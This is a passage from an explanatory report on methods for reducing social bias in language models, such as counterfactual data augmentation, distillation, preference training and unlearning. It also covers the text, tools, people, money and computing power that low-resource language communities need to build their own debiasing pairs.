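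### Pretraining from scratch with FairBERTa

FairBERTa is the largest of these experiments. Qian and colleagues gave it the same architecture as RoBERTa and trained it for 500,000 steps on 256 graphics processors. They divided RoBERTa's training text into chunks of 256 tokens. In each chunk that mentioned a group, their rewriting model changed the group of one randomly chosen person. The rewritten chunks replaced the originals, so the corpus stayed the same size. They did this with 16 GB of the text and again with the full 160 GB.

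| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Word-association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
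| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Average on six language tasks | 83.26 | 83.32 | 84.29 | 84.65 |

HolisticBias puts different descriptions of people into the same template sentences. Its score is the percentage of pairs of descriptions that the model treats significantly differently. The next row gives the percentage of word-association tests that find a significant bias. Lower is better for both, but the ideal CrowS-Pairs score is 50.

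On the small corpus (16 GB), FairBERTa did better than RoBERTa on five of the seven bias measures, the same on one and worse on CrowS-Pairs for age. CrowS-Pairs has only 87 pairs about age, so the rise from 50.6 to 63.2 comes from 11 pairs. On the large corpus (160 GB), FairBERTa did better on five measures and worse on two, and its gain on the HolisticBias gender score was much smaller. This comparison is less reliable because Qian and colleagues trained both of the 16 GB models themselves, but compared the 160 GB FairBERTa with the RoBERTa that its developers had released in 2019. Other differences in training could therefore affect the result.

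Performance on ordinary language tasks hardly changed, so swapping on this scale doesn't have to make a model less useful.

The same researchers got nearly as much improvement on one measure by rewriting much less text. They rewrote only the examples used to train a pretrained model for a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, rather than the whole corpus. They then counted how often the model's answer changed when they changed the group mentioned in a test example. For the large RoBERTa, the answer changed in 4.66% of cases after ordinary task training and 3.23% after training on rewritten examples. FairBERTa trained on the same rewritten examples reached 3.19%, so pretraining on rewritten text added almost nothing. However, the same rewriting model produced both the training and the test examples, which probably makes all the improvements look larger than they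 would with another test.

### Further training and the 2021 comparison

Few groups can afford to pretrain a model, so most studies train an existing one further. Meade and colleagues did this with CDA, one of five techniques in what they believed was the first large comparison of debiasing methods for pretrained models. Another was dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and may stop it from relying on unwanted associations. Both involved extra training on English Wikipedia, but only CDA used swapped text.

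The results for GPT-2 are awkward for CDA. In the table, 50 is ideal.

| GPT-2 | Untreated | CDA | Dropout, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.35 |
| StereoSet, race | 58.90 | 57.31 | 57.50 |
| StereoSet, religion | 63.26 | 63.55 | 64.17 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.87 | 56.87 | 57.63 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 59.69 | 60.66 | 60.47 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 62.86 | 51.43 | 52.38 |

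CDA and dropout are within a point of each other in every row, including the one with the large improvement for religion. The most likely explanation is that the extra training on Wikipedia caused most of the change and the swaps did very little. The results differed more for BERT, where CDA did better on some measures and dropout on others. Studies of CDA should therefore include a model given the same extra training on unswapped text, but many don't.

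Self-Debias, the method that reduced bias most consistently, uses no pairs or training. It describes the unwanted behaviour to the model, checks which next words the description makes more likely, and makes those words less likely in the real output.

Meade and colleagues also found that most of the methods harmed language ability. CDA raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 35.3, although it lowered BERT's, possibly because of the extra Wikipedia text. Scores on language-understanding tasks barely changed, perhaps because training for each task restored what the model had lost. The loss of language ability makes the bias scores harder to interpret, because a model that chooses more randomly also scores closer to 50, the unbiased score.

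Parihar and colleagues later reduced the damage by making the swapped text more natural. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) shows that targeting bias on one axis can also harm the model on another. On average across the mitigation techniques it tested, targeting racial bias lowered icat, the StereoSet score that combines bias and language ability, by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for professions. Targeting bias about professions lowered the professions score by 3.16. These averages are weak evidence about CDA in particular, but they are a good reason to test axes that the pairs don't cover.

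### Distillation with swapped roles

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is cheaper to run, which matters where money is short, but it can also inherit the teacher's bias. Gupta and colleagues, in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, tried to prevent this. The usual loss has two parts:

L = Σₜ [ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + KL(p ‖ p_teacher) ]

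The first part is the ordinary prediction loss on the training text. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's. CDA changes the first part by adding swapped text. To correct the second, Gupta and colleagues ran the teacher on both versions of each text and combined its predictions. Here is how three ways of combining them would work on an invented example:

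| Next word | After "She works as a" | After "He works as a" | Average | Larger value | Mean of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| teacher | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| engineer | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The last two columns are rescaled to add up to 1. All three methods give "nurse" and "engineer" the same probability. Taking the larger value favors words that are likely after at least one pronoun, while taking the mean of logarithms favors words that are likely after both.

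The researchers trained a student with half as many layers as GPT-2 and had it continue sentences about professions, such as "An animator is an artist who". They counted the continuations that leaned male and those that leaned female, then divided the smaller count by the larger, so a score of 1 means equal numbers. The teacher scored 0.56 and an ordinary student scored 0.49, so distillation made the bias slightly worse. Combining the teacher's predictions by taking the larger value raised the student's score only to 0.57. Adding swapped text raised it to 0.75, and doing both raised it to 0.90. Perplexity rose by about 2%, from 40.9 to 41.7.

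These gains didn't carry over to a different task. When the researchers used the models to identify people's professions from their biographies, the gap in accuracy between men and women was about 0.10 for every model, however it was trained. Deleting words such as "he" and "she" from the biographies reduced the gap to 0.066. The first test mostly checks whether the model writes "he" or "she", which the swapped text balances. The biography test depends on subtler associations, which the swaps seem not to have changed.

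### Preference training and unlearning

The methods so far treat both members of a pair equally. Preference training favors one of them. It uses pairs in which one text repeats a stereotype and the other contradicts it, like those in StereoSet. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual loss for a context x, an anti-stereotype a and a stereotype s is

L = −log σ( β [ log (p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)) − log (p(s | x) / p₀(s | x)) ] )

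where p₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the anti-stereotype gains probability relative to the stereotype.

DPO is an odd fit for debiasing because the goal is usually for the two texts to be equally likely, but the loss keeps falling after the anti-stereotype has become more likely than the stereotype. DPO can therefore replace one bias with its opposite. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3 8B's stereotype score fell steadily during DPO, and concluded that ending near 50 would take precise control of the training. Ordinary training on equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes didn't overshoot, but it reduced bias less.

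Their own method, BiasUnlearn, combines three losses. The first makes the model "forget" stereotypes:

L(forget) = −(2/β) log σ( −β log (p(s | x) / p₀(s | x)) )

If β is 1, this loss is 1.39 when the stereotype is as likely as before training, 0.81 when it is half as likely and 0.19 when it is a tenth as likely. The loss can't go below zero, so its effect on the model weakens as the stereotype becomes less likely. The second loss trains the model on anti-stereotypes in the usual way. The third keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model.

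To avoid overshooting, the researchers also mix some anti-stereotypes into the texts to be forgotten. If the stereotype score for an axis drops below 50, they swap the two sets and train in the other direction.

BiasUnlearn trains a common type of adapter called LoRA, which leaves the model's original tables of numbers fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction could be the product of two narrow tables, one with 8 columns and the other with 8 rows. Together they hold about 66,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. This makes training possible on much cheaper hardware.

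| Llama 3 8B | Before | After BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, overall | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.3 | 49.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 59.1 | 50.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 74.3 | 52.4 |

The StereoSet result partly reflects the method's design, because the method uses that score to decide when to reverse direction. The CrowS-Pairs results are better evidence, since the model didn't train on those sentences. The model's StereoSet language score fell by only 0.4 points. In a separate test on a version of GPT-2, leaving out the second loss reduced the language score from 93.0 to 57.7, so training a model to forget stereotypes without teaching it anything in their place can badly damage it.

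The adapter trained on base Llama 3 also worked on the instruction-following version, where Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the stereotype score from 66.0 to 50.8. A group with little money could therefore train one adapter and reuse it on related models, though it should test the adapter on each one.

Liu and colleagues compare BiasUnlearn with a method they call CDA, but that method trains on StereoSet's anti-stereotypes and doesn't swap groups, so its results shouldn't count for or against CDA in the usual sense. Writing StereoSet's pairs also requires knowing which stereotypes exist, whereas counterfactual pairs made by swapping "he" and "she" can balance associations that nobody has thought to list.

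### Reinforcement learning with pairs of prompts

Chatbots usually go through reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores their answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one common form, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward r then becomes

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

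Training makes answers with a positive A more likely. The least biased answer can get a positive A even if all the answers are biased.

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on about 21,000 prompts, using GRPO with a reward model that scores bias. GRPO reduced bias more than DPO or an older form of reinforcement learning on all the study's benchmarks, and the model's score on a test of factual misconceptions also improved. But the reward model was trained partly on sentences from one of those benchmarks, BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. The prompts were also not counterfactual pairs, so the study is evidence for the training method but not for or against swapping.

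Demir and colleagues used counterfactual pairs and found that reinforcement learning can itself create bias. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and a standard reward model for helpfulness. When they gave the reward model identical answers to two versions of a prompt, it scored the answer higher under the "white" version in 69% of cases and under the "male" version in 74%.

A constant bonus of this kind does no harm in GRPO because every answer in a group gets it. But the reward model gave answers an extra bonus under the version of the prompt they were written for, which encourages the chatbot to tailor its answers to race and gender. GRPO can't correct this because it never compares answers written for one version of a prompt with answers written for the other.

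Response matching is one remedy. Another, which worked better, compares rewards:

L = ½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

Here x and x′ are the two prompts, y and y′ are the model's answers to them, τ swaps the group words in an answer, and E is an average over many answers. Suppose x asks for advice for a woman and x′ for a man. The first term changes "he" to "she" in the answers written for the man and scores both sets as advice for the woman. Any difference in score then reflects the quality of the advice, and the two sets can still use different wording.

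Three language models rated the answers, scoring this method highest and ordinary reinforcement learning lowest. Response matching did well on yes/no questions but poorly on longer answers, where the model kept inserting phrases about race or gender. A weakness of the ratings is that the rating models saw one answer at a time and had to estimate how it would have differed for another group, even though the real answer for that group was available.

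None of the methods fully prevented bias from growing. On yes/no decisions, the reward-matching models without the swap ended up far more biased than the starting model, which was even-handed but unhelpful. This was a research experiment at Meta on another company's small model, so it does not show how Meta trains the models it releases.

Training may not be the best way to reduce bias in a chatbot. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training models with four ways of instructing them. In one test question, the model reads about a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair, and has to say which is productive. The bias-free score is the percentage of answers that avoid the stereotype.

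For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 52.4 without treatment, 52.1 after ordinary training on StereoSet's anti-stereotypes and 58.6 after DPO. Telling the model to think step by step and avoid bias raised it to 82.8, and having it first rewrite the question to remove bias raised it to 95.5. One training method matched the step-by-step prompt's 82.8. It trains a copy of the model to be biased and then subtracts the resulting changes from the original.

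The score is lenient, since a model that always picked the wheelchair user would get 100. The training texts were also short descriptions of people, unlike the test questions. Even so, a developer should try a good instruction before paying for training. The main limitation of an instruction is that the model has to recognise a stereotype to avoid it, and it is less likely to recognise one that rarely appears in its training text.

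### How few pairs can be enough

The most encouraging evidence for small datasets comes from machine translation. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne compared a handmade dataset of 388 sentences with a much larger automatic one. The handmade set had a male and a female version of a sentence such as "The engineer finished her work" for each of 194 professions. They translated these sentences by machine and corrected the translations by hand. The automatic set contained every training sentence with a gendered English word, plus a gender-swapped, machine-translated copy of each. For German, it had about 4 million sentences.

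The table shows the percentage of WinoMT sentences in which each system gave the person the right gender. BLEU, a measure of general translation quality, is in brackets.

| Training | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1 (42.7) | 49.6 (27.8) | 51.3 (23.8) |
| Large automatic set | 64.0 (42.5) | 52.8 (27.7) | 48.3 (23.8) |
| 388 handmade sentences | 78.3 (40.8) | 68.6 (26.7) | 65.7 (22.9) |
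| 388 sentences, with a penalty on change | 74.2 (42.2) | 67.8 (27.2) | 65.2 (23.3) |
| Original system, corrected by the retrained one | 81.7 (42.5) | 68.4 (27.7) | 63.8 (23.6) |

The handmade sentences worked far better in all three languages, and training on them took minutes on a single processor. This shows that a few hundred clean examples can beat millions of poor ones. It doesn't prove that small sets are better in general, because the automatic set was also of lower quality. The biased original system had translated the swapped sentences in that set, which probably put some of the bias back.

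The cost was a drop in general translation quality, since the system began to forget what it knew about other kinds of sentences. Saunders and Byrne reduced this in two ways. The first adds a penalty to the loss:

L′ = L + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ⁰)²

Here θⱼ⁰ is the original value of parameter j, and Fⱼ estimates how much the system's existing abilities depend on it. The penalty for changing a parameter grows with this estimate, so training can still change unimportant parameters freely.

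The second way leaves the original system unchanged. That system translates the sentence, a program lists versions of the translation with different gender endings, and the retrained system picks the most probable one. Only the endings can change, so translation quality hardly drops. The method also works on commercial systems that outsiders can't retrain. For Google's Spanish translations, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 68.9%. It requires a list of gendered word forms, which the researchers produced with existing language tools for German and Spanish and a short set of suffixes for Hebrew.

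A model can learn only a narrow range of things from a handmade set this small. Each sentence mentions only one person, so the model gets no practice in working out whom a pronoun refers to, which Naik and colleagues' systems often got wrong. The set also doesn't address religion, caste or any other axis of bias.

A few hundred pairs can change how a system uses words it has already learned, but can't teach it a language. Saunders and Byrne repeated the experiment after removing the test's professions from the handmade set. Accuracy still rose by 11 points in German and 14 in Spanish, so those systems had learned something general about gender. In Hebrew it rose by only 5 points. The Hebrew system had originally trained on 185,000 sentence pairs, compared with at least 10 million for the other two, and had probably learned fewer of the feminine forms it needed. For a language with so little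 parallel text, the handmade set should include as many of the important words as possible, because the system is less likely to generalize to the rest.

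## What a society needs before it can make its own pairs

Saunders and Byrne's 388 sentences were useful because people could correct the translations, the researchers could retrain a system, and the system had already learned some of the language. Many societies lack at least one of these. A full project has seven requirements, listed here roughly in the order they arise.

| Requirement | Purpose | If it is missing |
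|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Supplies natural sentences to swap | Writers have to invent sentences, which tend to be fewer and more alike |
| Language tools | Find text in the right language, analyse it and change word endings | People do this by hand, or programs leave errors in the pairs |
| Writers and reviewers | Choose terms, write pairs and reject bad ones | Mistakes go straight into the training data |
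| People who can train models | Use the pairs to change a model | The pairs sit unused, or an outside developer decides what to do with them |
| Money | Pays for working time and equipment | The work depends on volunteers and stops when they do |
| Computing power | Runs the training | The group can train only small models or adapters, or has to rent hardware |
| A model that handles the language | Gives the project something to debias, and may help to write the pairs | A few thousand pairs can't teach a model the language |

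### Raw text

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web, and developers take much of their training text from its archives. *Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) reports that English made up 45.51% of one crawl from 2024, Indonesian 0.92% and Thai 0.41%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, gives newer figures from a 2026 crawl.

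| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 |
| Thai | 70 | 0.37 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Guarani | 6 | 0.001 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

A large population doesn't guarantee much text. Tagalog has more than 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but just over a quarter of its share of pages, because people in the Philippines mostly use English online. The figures are approximate, and the program that identified the languages probably undercounts some that don't use the Latin alphabet.

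Ready-made datasets are even more unevenly distributed across languages than web pages. On Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, English makes up 57.4% of dataset volume and Arabic 0.2%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Arabic has 0.7% of web pages and 4.1% of the world's speakers.

Researchers usually describe these differences with a scale from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of Wikipedia pages, a proxy for unlabelled text, and the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues.

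| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no text or labelled data | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Some text, a few labelled datasets | Zulu, Maltese | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3 | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
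| 4 | Very large amounts of text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Very large amounts of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages. The classification is six years old and some languages have gained a lot of data since, but the overall pattern remains. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a collection of web text in 2,282 languages, classifies only 155 as high- or medium-resource.

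### How much text 20,000 pairs require

Suppose a project wants 20,000 counterfactual pairs, about a fifth as many as PANDA has, and a tenth of the sentences in its corpus mention a person in a form that can be swapped. It then needs

20,000 / 0.1 = 200,000 usable sentences

A tenth is a reasonable assumption for gender. In the Wikipedia text that Zmigrod and colleagues used, between 7% and 20% of sentences contained a noun their program could change. The share could be much lower for a religion or ethnic group that people seldom write about. If it were 1%, the project would need 2 million sentences.

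A rough estimate shows which languages could supply this much from a single crawl, assuming 2 billion pages and ten usable sentences per page.

| Language | Pages | Usable sentences | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 7,400,000 | 74,000,000 | 7,400,000 |
| Kinyarwanda | 60,000 | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Guarani | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Fijian | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

Thai has far more text than the project needs, Guarani has only just enough, and Fijian has a tenth of the required amount. The estimates for Kinyarwanda, Guarani and Fijian are probably too high, because these languages don't have separate words for "he" and "she", so fewer of their sentences would have anything to swap. Older crawls would add some text, but many of their pages are repeats.

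Actual counts for other small languages are similar. *Infini-News* (2026) indexes 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, and one of its two language classifiers labels 6,612 of them as Eastern Mari, a language of central Russia. If these articles have the archive's median length of 1,995 characters, and sentences average about 100 characters, they contain about 132,000 sentences. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) counted sentences in OPUS, a large public collection of translated text. It found about 15.6 billion for large languages with institutional support, and about 42,000 for medium-sized languages that people use at home but that lack such support.

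A project without enough text can have people write sentences from scratch, as Saunders and Byrne did. This works for a small set, but people writing 20,000 pairs would probably reuse a few sentence patterns, and the model would be trained on few examples of how people really write about the groups concerned.

### The quality of what the web provides

Much of the text in small languages is also unusable. *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva, 2025) examined the English, Sinhala and Tamil parts of CCMatrix and CCAligned, two translation corpora that programs had collected from the web. A common way to clean such a corpus is to rank the sentence pairs by similarity of meaning, using a multilingual model, and keep the highest-ranked ones.

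They did this with three models and had professional translators check random samples from the top 100,000 pairs. The samples still contained many bad pairs. One English–Sinhala pair had the same list of measurements on both sides, and another had Armenian in place of English. One Sinhala sentence contained the English website notice "Your comment is awaiting moderation". Two of the models ranked pairs with the same numbers on both sides higher, because these look like perfect matches.

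Simple rules for removing repeated and nearly repeated sentences raised the score of one English–Tamil translation system by 18.6 points on chrF++, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. But cleaning leaves less text. The two corpora have only 215,966 and 260,118 Sinhala–Tamil pairs before cleaning, not much more than the 200,000 sentences in the calculation above. If 100,000 good pairs remain, a project that needs both languages would get about 10,000 counterfactual pairs. A project in Sinhala alone would have more to choose from, since CCMatrix has 6.3 million English–Sinhala pairs.

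*Parallel Corpora for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Indic Languages* (Raja and Vats, 2025) describes a similar range for the languages of India. The largest translation corpus has 230 million sentence pairs across 22 languages, while one of the few for Sanskrit has 93,000. Santali, Maithili and Konkani don't have enough sentence pairs to train a good translation system. Most of the corpora come from news, government documents and religious texts, so pairs made from them would contain few of the casual remarks in which people express stereotypes about their neighbours.

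### Language tools

Before a project can swap anything, it needs a program that recognises its language. If the program makes mistakes, the corpus can fill with text in a related language, where the term list matches few words or the wrong ones. The two classifiers in *Infini-News* agree on most languages, but one tends to assign more articles to low-resource languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles results in which GPT-4o correctly named the language of a text 80.0% of the time for African languages and 97.9% of the time for those of western, northern and southern Europe. In 2026 Common Crawl and several language communities released a test for such programs, but it covers only 109 languages.

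If the language marks gender or other features on many words, the project also needs treebanks and analysers, or people to do their work.

Making pairs is easier if speakers agree on a written standard. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their test because the language has two competing standards and two writing systems. Azime and colleagues list Central Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, once in Latin script and once in Arabic script. A project in such a language must either choose one form and serve only some readers, or prepare its term list and pairs twice. Reviewers may also reject a correct sentence because they would spell it differently.

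### Writers and reviewers

To write a good pair, a speaker of the language also has to know its written standard, follow detailed instructions and notice when a swap has made a sentence odd or insulting. Even professionals often get such work wrong. For M-GATE, three linguists per language, most with at least ten years' experience, wrote sentences to test models' grammar, checked one another's work and rejected about one sentence in six.

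*SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of replies to rumours on social media, gives an idea of what a careful project involves. The researchers recruited native speakers of nine languages through universities and research institutes. Each person had 40 minutes of training and then labelled 60 practice examples in English, and the researchers compared these labels with their own. Using English is convenient for speakers of Czech or Hindi at a university, but elsewhere it would exclude anyone who knows only the local language, including many of the people the stereotypes are about.

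Published studies often give too little information to judge whether the writers were qualified. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,667 annotation tasks, in which people label or judge text, from 1,603 papers. The papers gave the recruitment method for 90.4% of the tasks, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Some researchers may have checked proficiency and training without reporting them, but anyone who wants to reuse a dataset in a small language may be unable to find out whether fluent speakers made it.

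A society also needs researchers who speak its language. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025), a review of 54 studies on generating text with little data, cites evidence that datasets tend to exist where researchers are fluent in the language. The languages that appeared most often in the studies were Bengali, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Turkish, which all have tens of millions of speakers. A language with 300,000 speakers may have no researcher who is fluent in it.

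### People who can train models

A project also needs someone who can prepare the data, run the training and recognise when a model has got worse. One or two people may be enough for a small adapter, but they need to be available throughout the project and preferably afterwards, since the training may have to be repeated for a new version of the model.

There is little good evidence on how many such people small societies have. Azime and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to native speakers and technologists in several African countries. A few respondents mentioned university departments or research centres, but very few could name a collaboration between universities and companies. Such a survey can miss activity that the respondents haven't heard of, but it suggests that a group with good pairs might struggle to find someone nearby who could train a model on them.

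An outside laboratory can supply what a society lacks, but the laboratory then chooses the model, the measure of success and how much ordinary performance to give up. Local reviewers should at least see the trained model's output before the laboratory releases the model.

### Money

Collecting as many rewrites as PANDA has would cost surprisingly little in wages. Assume that each of the 98,583 rewrites takes three minutes and that writers earn 20 dollars an hour:

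98,583 × 3 / 60 ≈ 4,930 hours

4,930 × 20 ≈ 98,600 dollars

The same assumptions give the cost of smaller sets.

| Number of rewrites | Hours | Wages (dollars) | Hours each for ten writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | 19 | 388 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100 |
| 98,583 | 4,930 | 98,600 | 493 |

Three minutes is a reasonable guess for a short passage. The annotators for *SCRum-9* worked about 405 hours at $20 an hour, about $8,150 in total. That is 3.2 minutes and $1.08 for each of the 7,516 finished examples, counting the work of the two or three people who labelled it. Choosing a label is quicker than rewriting a passage, so long passages could easily take more than three minutes.

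The wages above don't include checking the rewrites. If a second person spends a minute on each rewrite and rejects one in six, as in M-GATE, the total for the largest set rises to about 7,900 hours and $158,000. Managers, training sessions and software would add to the cost.

For a large AI laboratory, this is a modest sum. For a university department in a poor country, it may be out of reach, although local wages could be well below 20 dollars an hour. The harder problem is finding the people. Ten writers would each need to work 493 hours, or about 12 weeks full-time. PANDA had more than 500 workers. A small language may have only a handful of people who can write it to a professional standard, and they probably already work as teachers, translators or journalists. Doubling the pay might attract more of them, but it can't quickly create new ones, and the project would still need a parser.

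Public funding is uncertain too. Azime and colleagues report that 12 of Africa's 54 countries have a national AI policy, and most of the people they surveyed didn't know of any government investment. Even those 12 policies may not include a budget for language work.

### Computing power

Computing power varies more than any other requirement. Pretraining FairBERTa took 256 graphics processors, while Saunders and Byrne retrained their translation systems in minutes on one. A group that trains an adapter on a few thousand pairs can rent the computing power briefly. A society that lacks the computing power to pretrain a model on balanced text may therefore still be able to debias an existing one.

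Using an existing model to write or check text is also cheap. M-GATE's grammar test has 100 sentences in each of 30 languages, and running it cost between 2 cents and 240 dollars, depending on the model and its settings. At the highest rate, having a model judge 20,000 sentences would cost about 1,600 dollars. But a group that relies on a company's online model may not be able to retrain it, and the company can withdraw it.

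### A model that already handles the language

If a model works poorly in a language, training it on pairs in that language does little good, and testing it for bias can be misleading. Zhou and Lu measured bias in Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model that they say lacks proper support for Thai. On a scale where 0 means no bias, it scored 12.96 in Thai and 26.40 in Chinese. They attribute the low Thai score to the model's poor understanding of Thai, not to fairness.

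Some models can't hold a simple exchange in a small language. Azime and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o replied in the language of the prompt. It did so reliably in Swahili but often failed or switched to English in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. A group in this position first needs enough ordinary text in its language to train a model further, and that text is in short supply.

### Whether large models now make the work cheap

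Large models might make most of these requirements out of date. If a model could write sentences, change the endings and check the results, a project would need only a good prompt and a small budget. Kunilovskaya and colleagues provide some support for this, though the papers they used were in English. Experts spent about 6,300 euros' worth of time recording the details of 72 annotation tasks, or about 88 euros per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same for 2,667 tasks for 8,300 euros, or about 3 euros each, and agreed with the final expert answers about as well as individual experts agreed with one another.

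M-GATE's results can be compared across languages because models translated the same English texts into each one and back. A panel of other models then scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. The scores below are averages over all the models tested.

| Language | Share of web pages (%) | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 2.53 | 0.89 |
| German | 5.98 | 0.88 |
| French | 4.61 | 0.87 |
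| Maltese | 0.003 | 0.74 |
| Guarani | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| Quechua | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Fijian | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

For German, French and Portuguese, the optimist is largely right, provided that people check a sample.

Maltese is an exception to the pattern that languages with less web text score lower. It has the same share of web pages as Kinyarwanda, but it is an official language of the European Union. Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated documents and long-term institutional support have made up for the lack of web text. A small society can therefore get good results from large models if somebody has paid for good text over many years. A model could probably draft pairs in Maltese too, but native speakers should read most of them.

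For Guarani, Quechua and Fijian, an average model loses most of the meaning, so correcting its drafts could take longer than writing the pairs by hand. The best models do much better. On the ten languages with the least support, which include these three and Maltese, the best recent models score about 0.74, while the earliest models in the study averaged about 0.33. Progress has been rapid, so a project that gave up on a model in 2025 should try again with a current one. But 0.74 is an average over the ten languages, and the weakest could still score far lower.

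The translation scores are also weak evidence of how well the models understand implied meaning, which matters most here. The models did worst on it, averaging 0.62, compared with 0.79 on simpler control sentences. Stereotypes are often implied. A sentence such as "He's from there, but he's very honest" insults a group without directly saying anything about it, and a model that misses the implication can't tell whether a rewrite has kept it.

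Models are also unreliable as the only reviewers. On M-GATE's hardest grammar items, which the linguists designed to fool models, the best models judged about 68% of sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Models did far better on a sample of ordinary errors, so they can already remove many bad pairs. The errors they miss tend to be specific to the language. For example, three of five models accepted a Fijian sentence that used *kana* (to eat) where the grammar requires *kania* (to eat something). Models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones, so a set of pairs that has passed an automatic check may contain more errors than it appears to.

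For a language like Fijian, the more sensible plan is to pay a few speakers to write several hundred pairs, with a model suggesting sentences and catching obvious mistakes. Some of these pairs can then serve as a test for each new model until one is good enough to write the first drafts.

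## Finding out which groups and stereotypes matter locally

Before local writers can produce pairs, someone has to decide which groups to swap. Copying the groups from an existing dataset is quick, but most of these datasets come from the United States. StereoSet includes seven African nationalities, but Americans supplied all the stereotypes about them. Nationality is also too broad a category for a country like Kenya, where many of the stereotypes people hold are about other Kenyans.

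A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) distinguishes it from prejudice, a negative feeling about a group, and from discrimination, an action that disadvantages the group. Datasets usually record a stereotype as an identity term, such as "nurses", and an attribute, such as "unprofessional", both of which vary from place to place.

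For *SAFARI* (2026), Verma, Ammah and colleagues asked people in four African countries for stereotypes they knew. Ethnicity and gender came up most often overall. The third most common category was region in Nigeria and profession in Ghana, where people mentioned the stereotypes that police officers are corrupt and politicians lie. In South Africa, race and nationality ranked high. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023), Dev, Goyal and colleagues collected at least 327 stereotypes about regions and states and 121 about caste in India. *SESGO* (2025), a Spanish-language test that draws on Latin American sayings, covers social class and migration status as well as gender and race.

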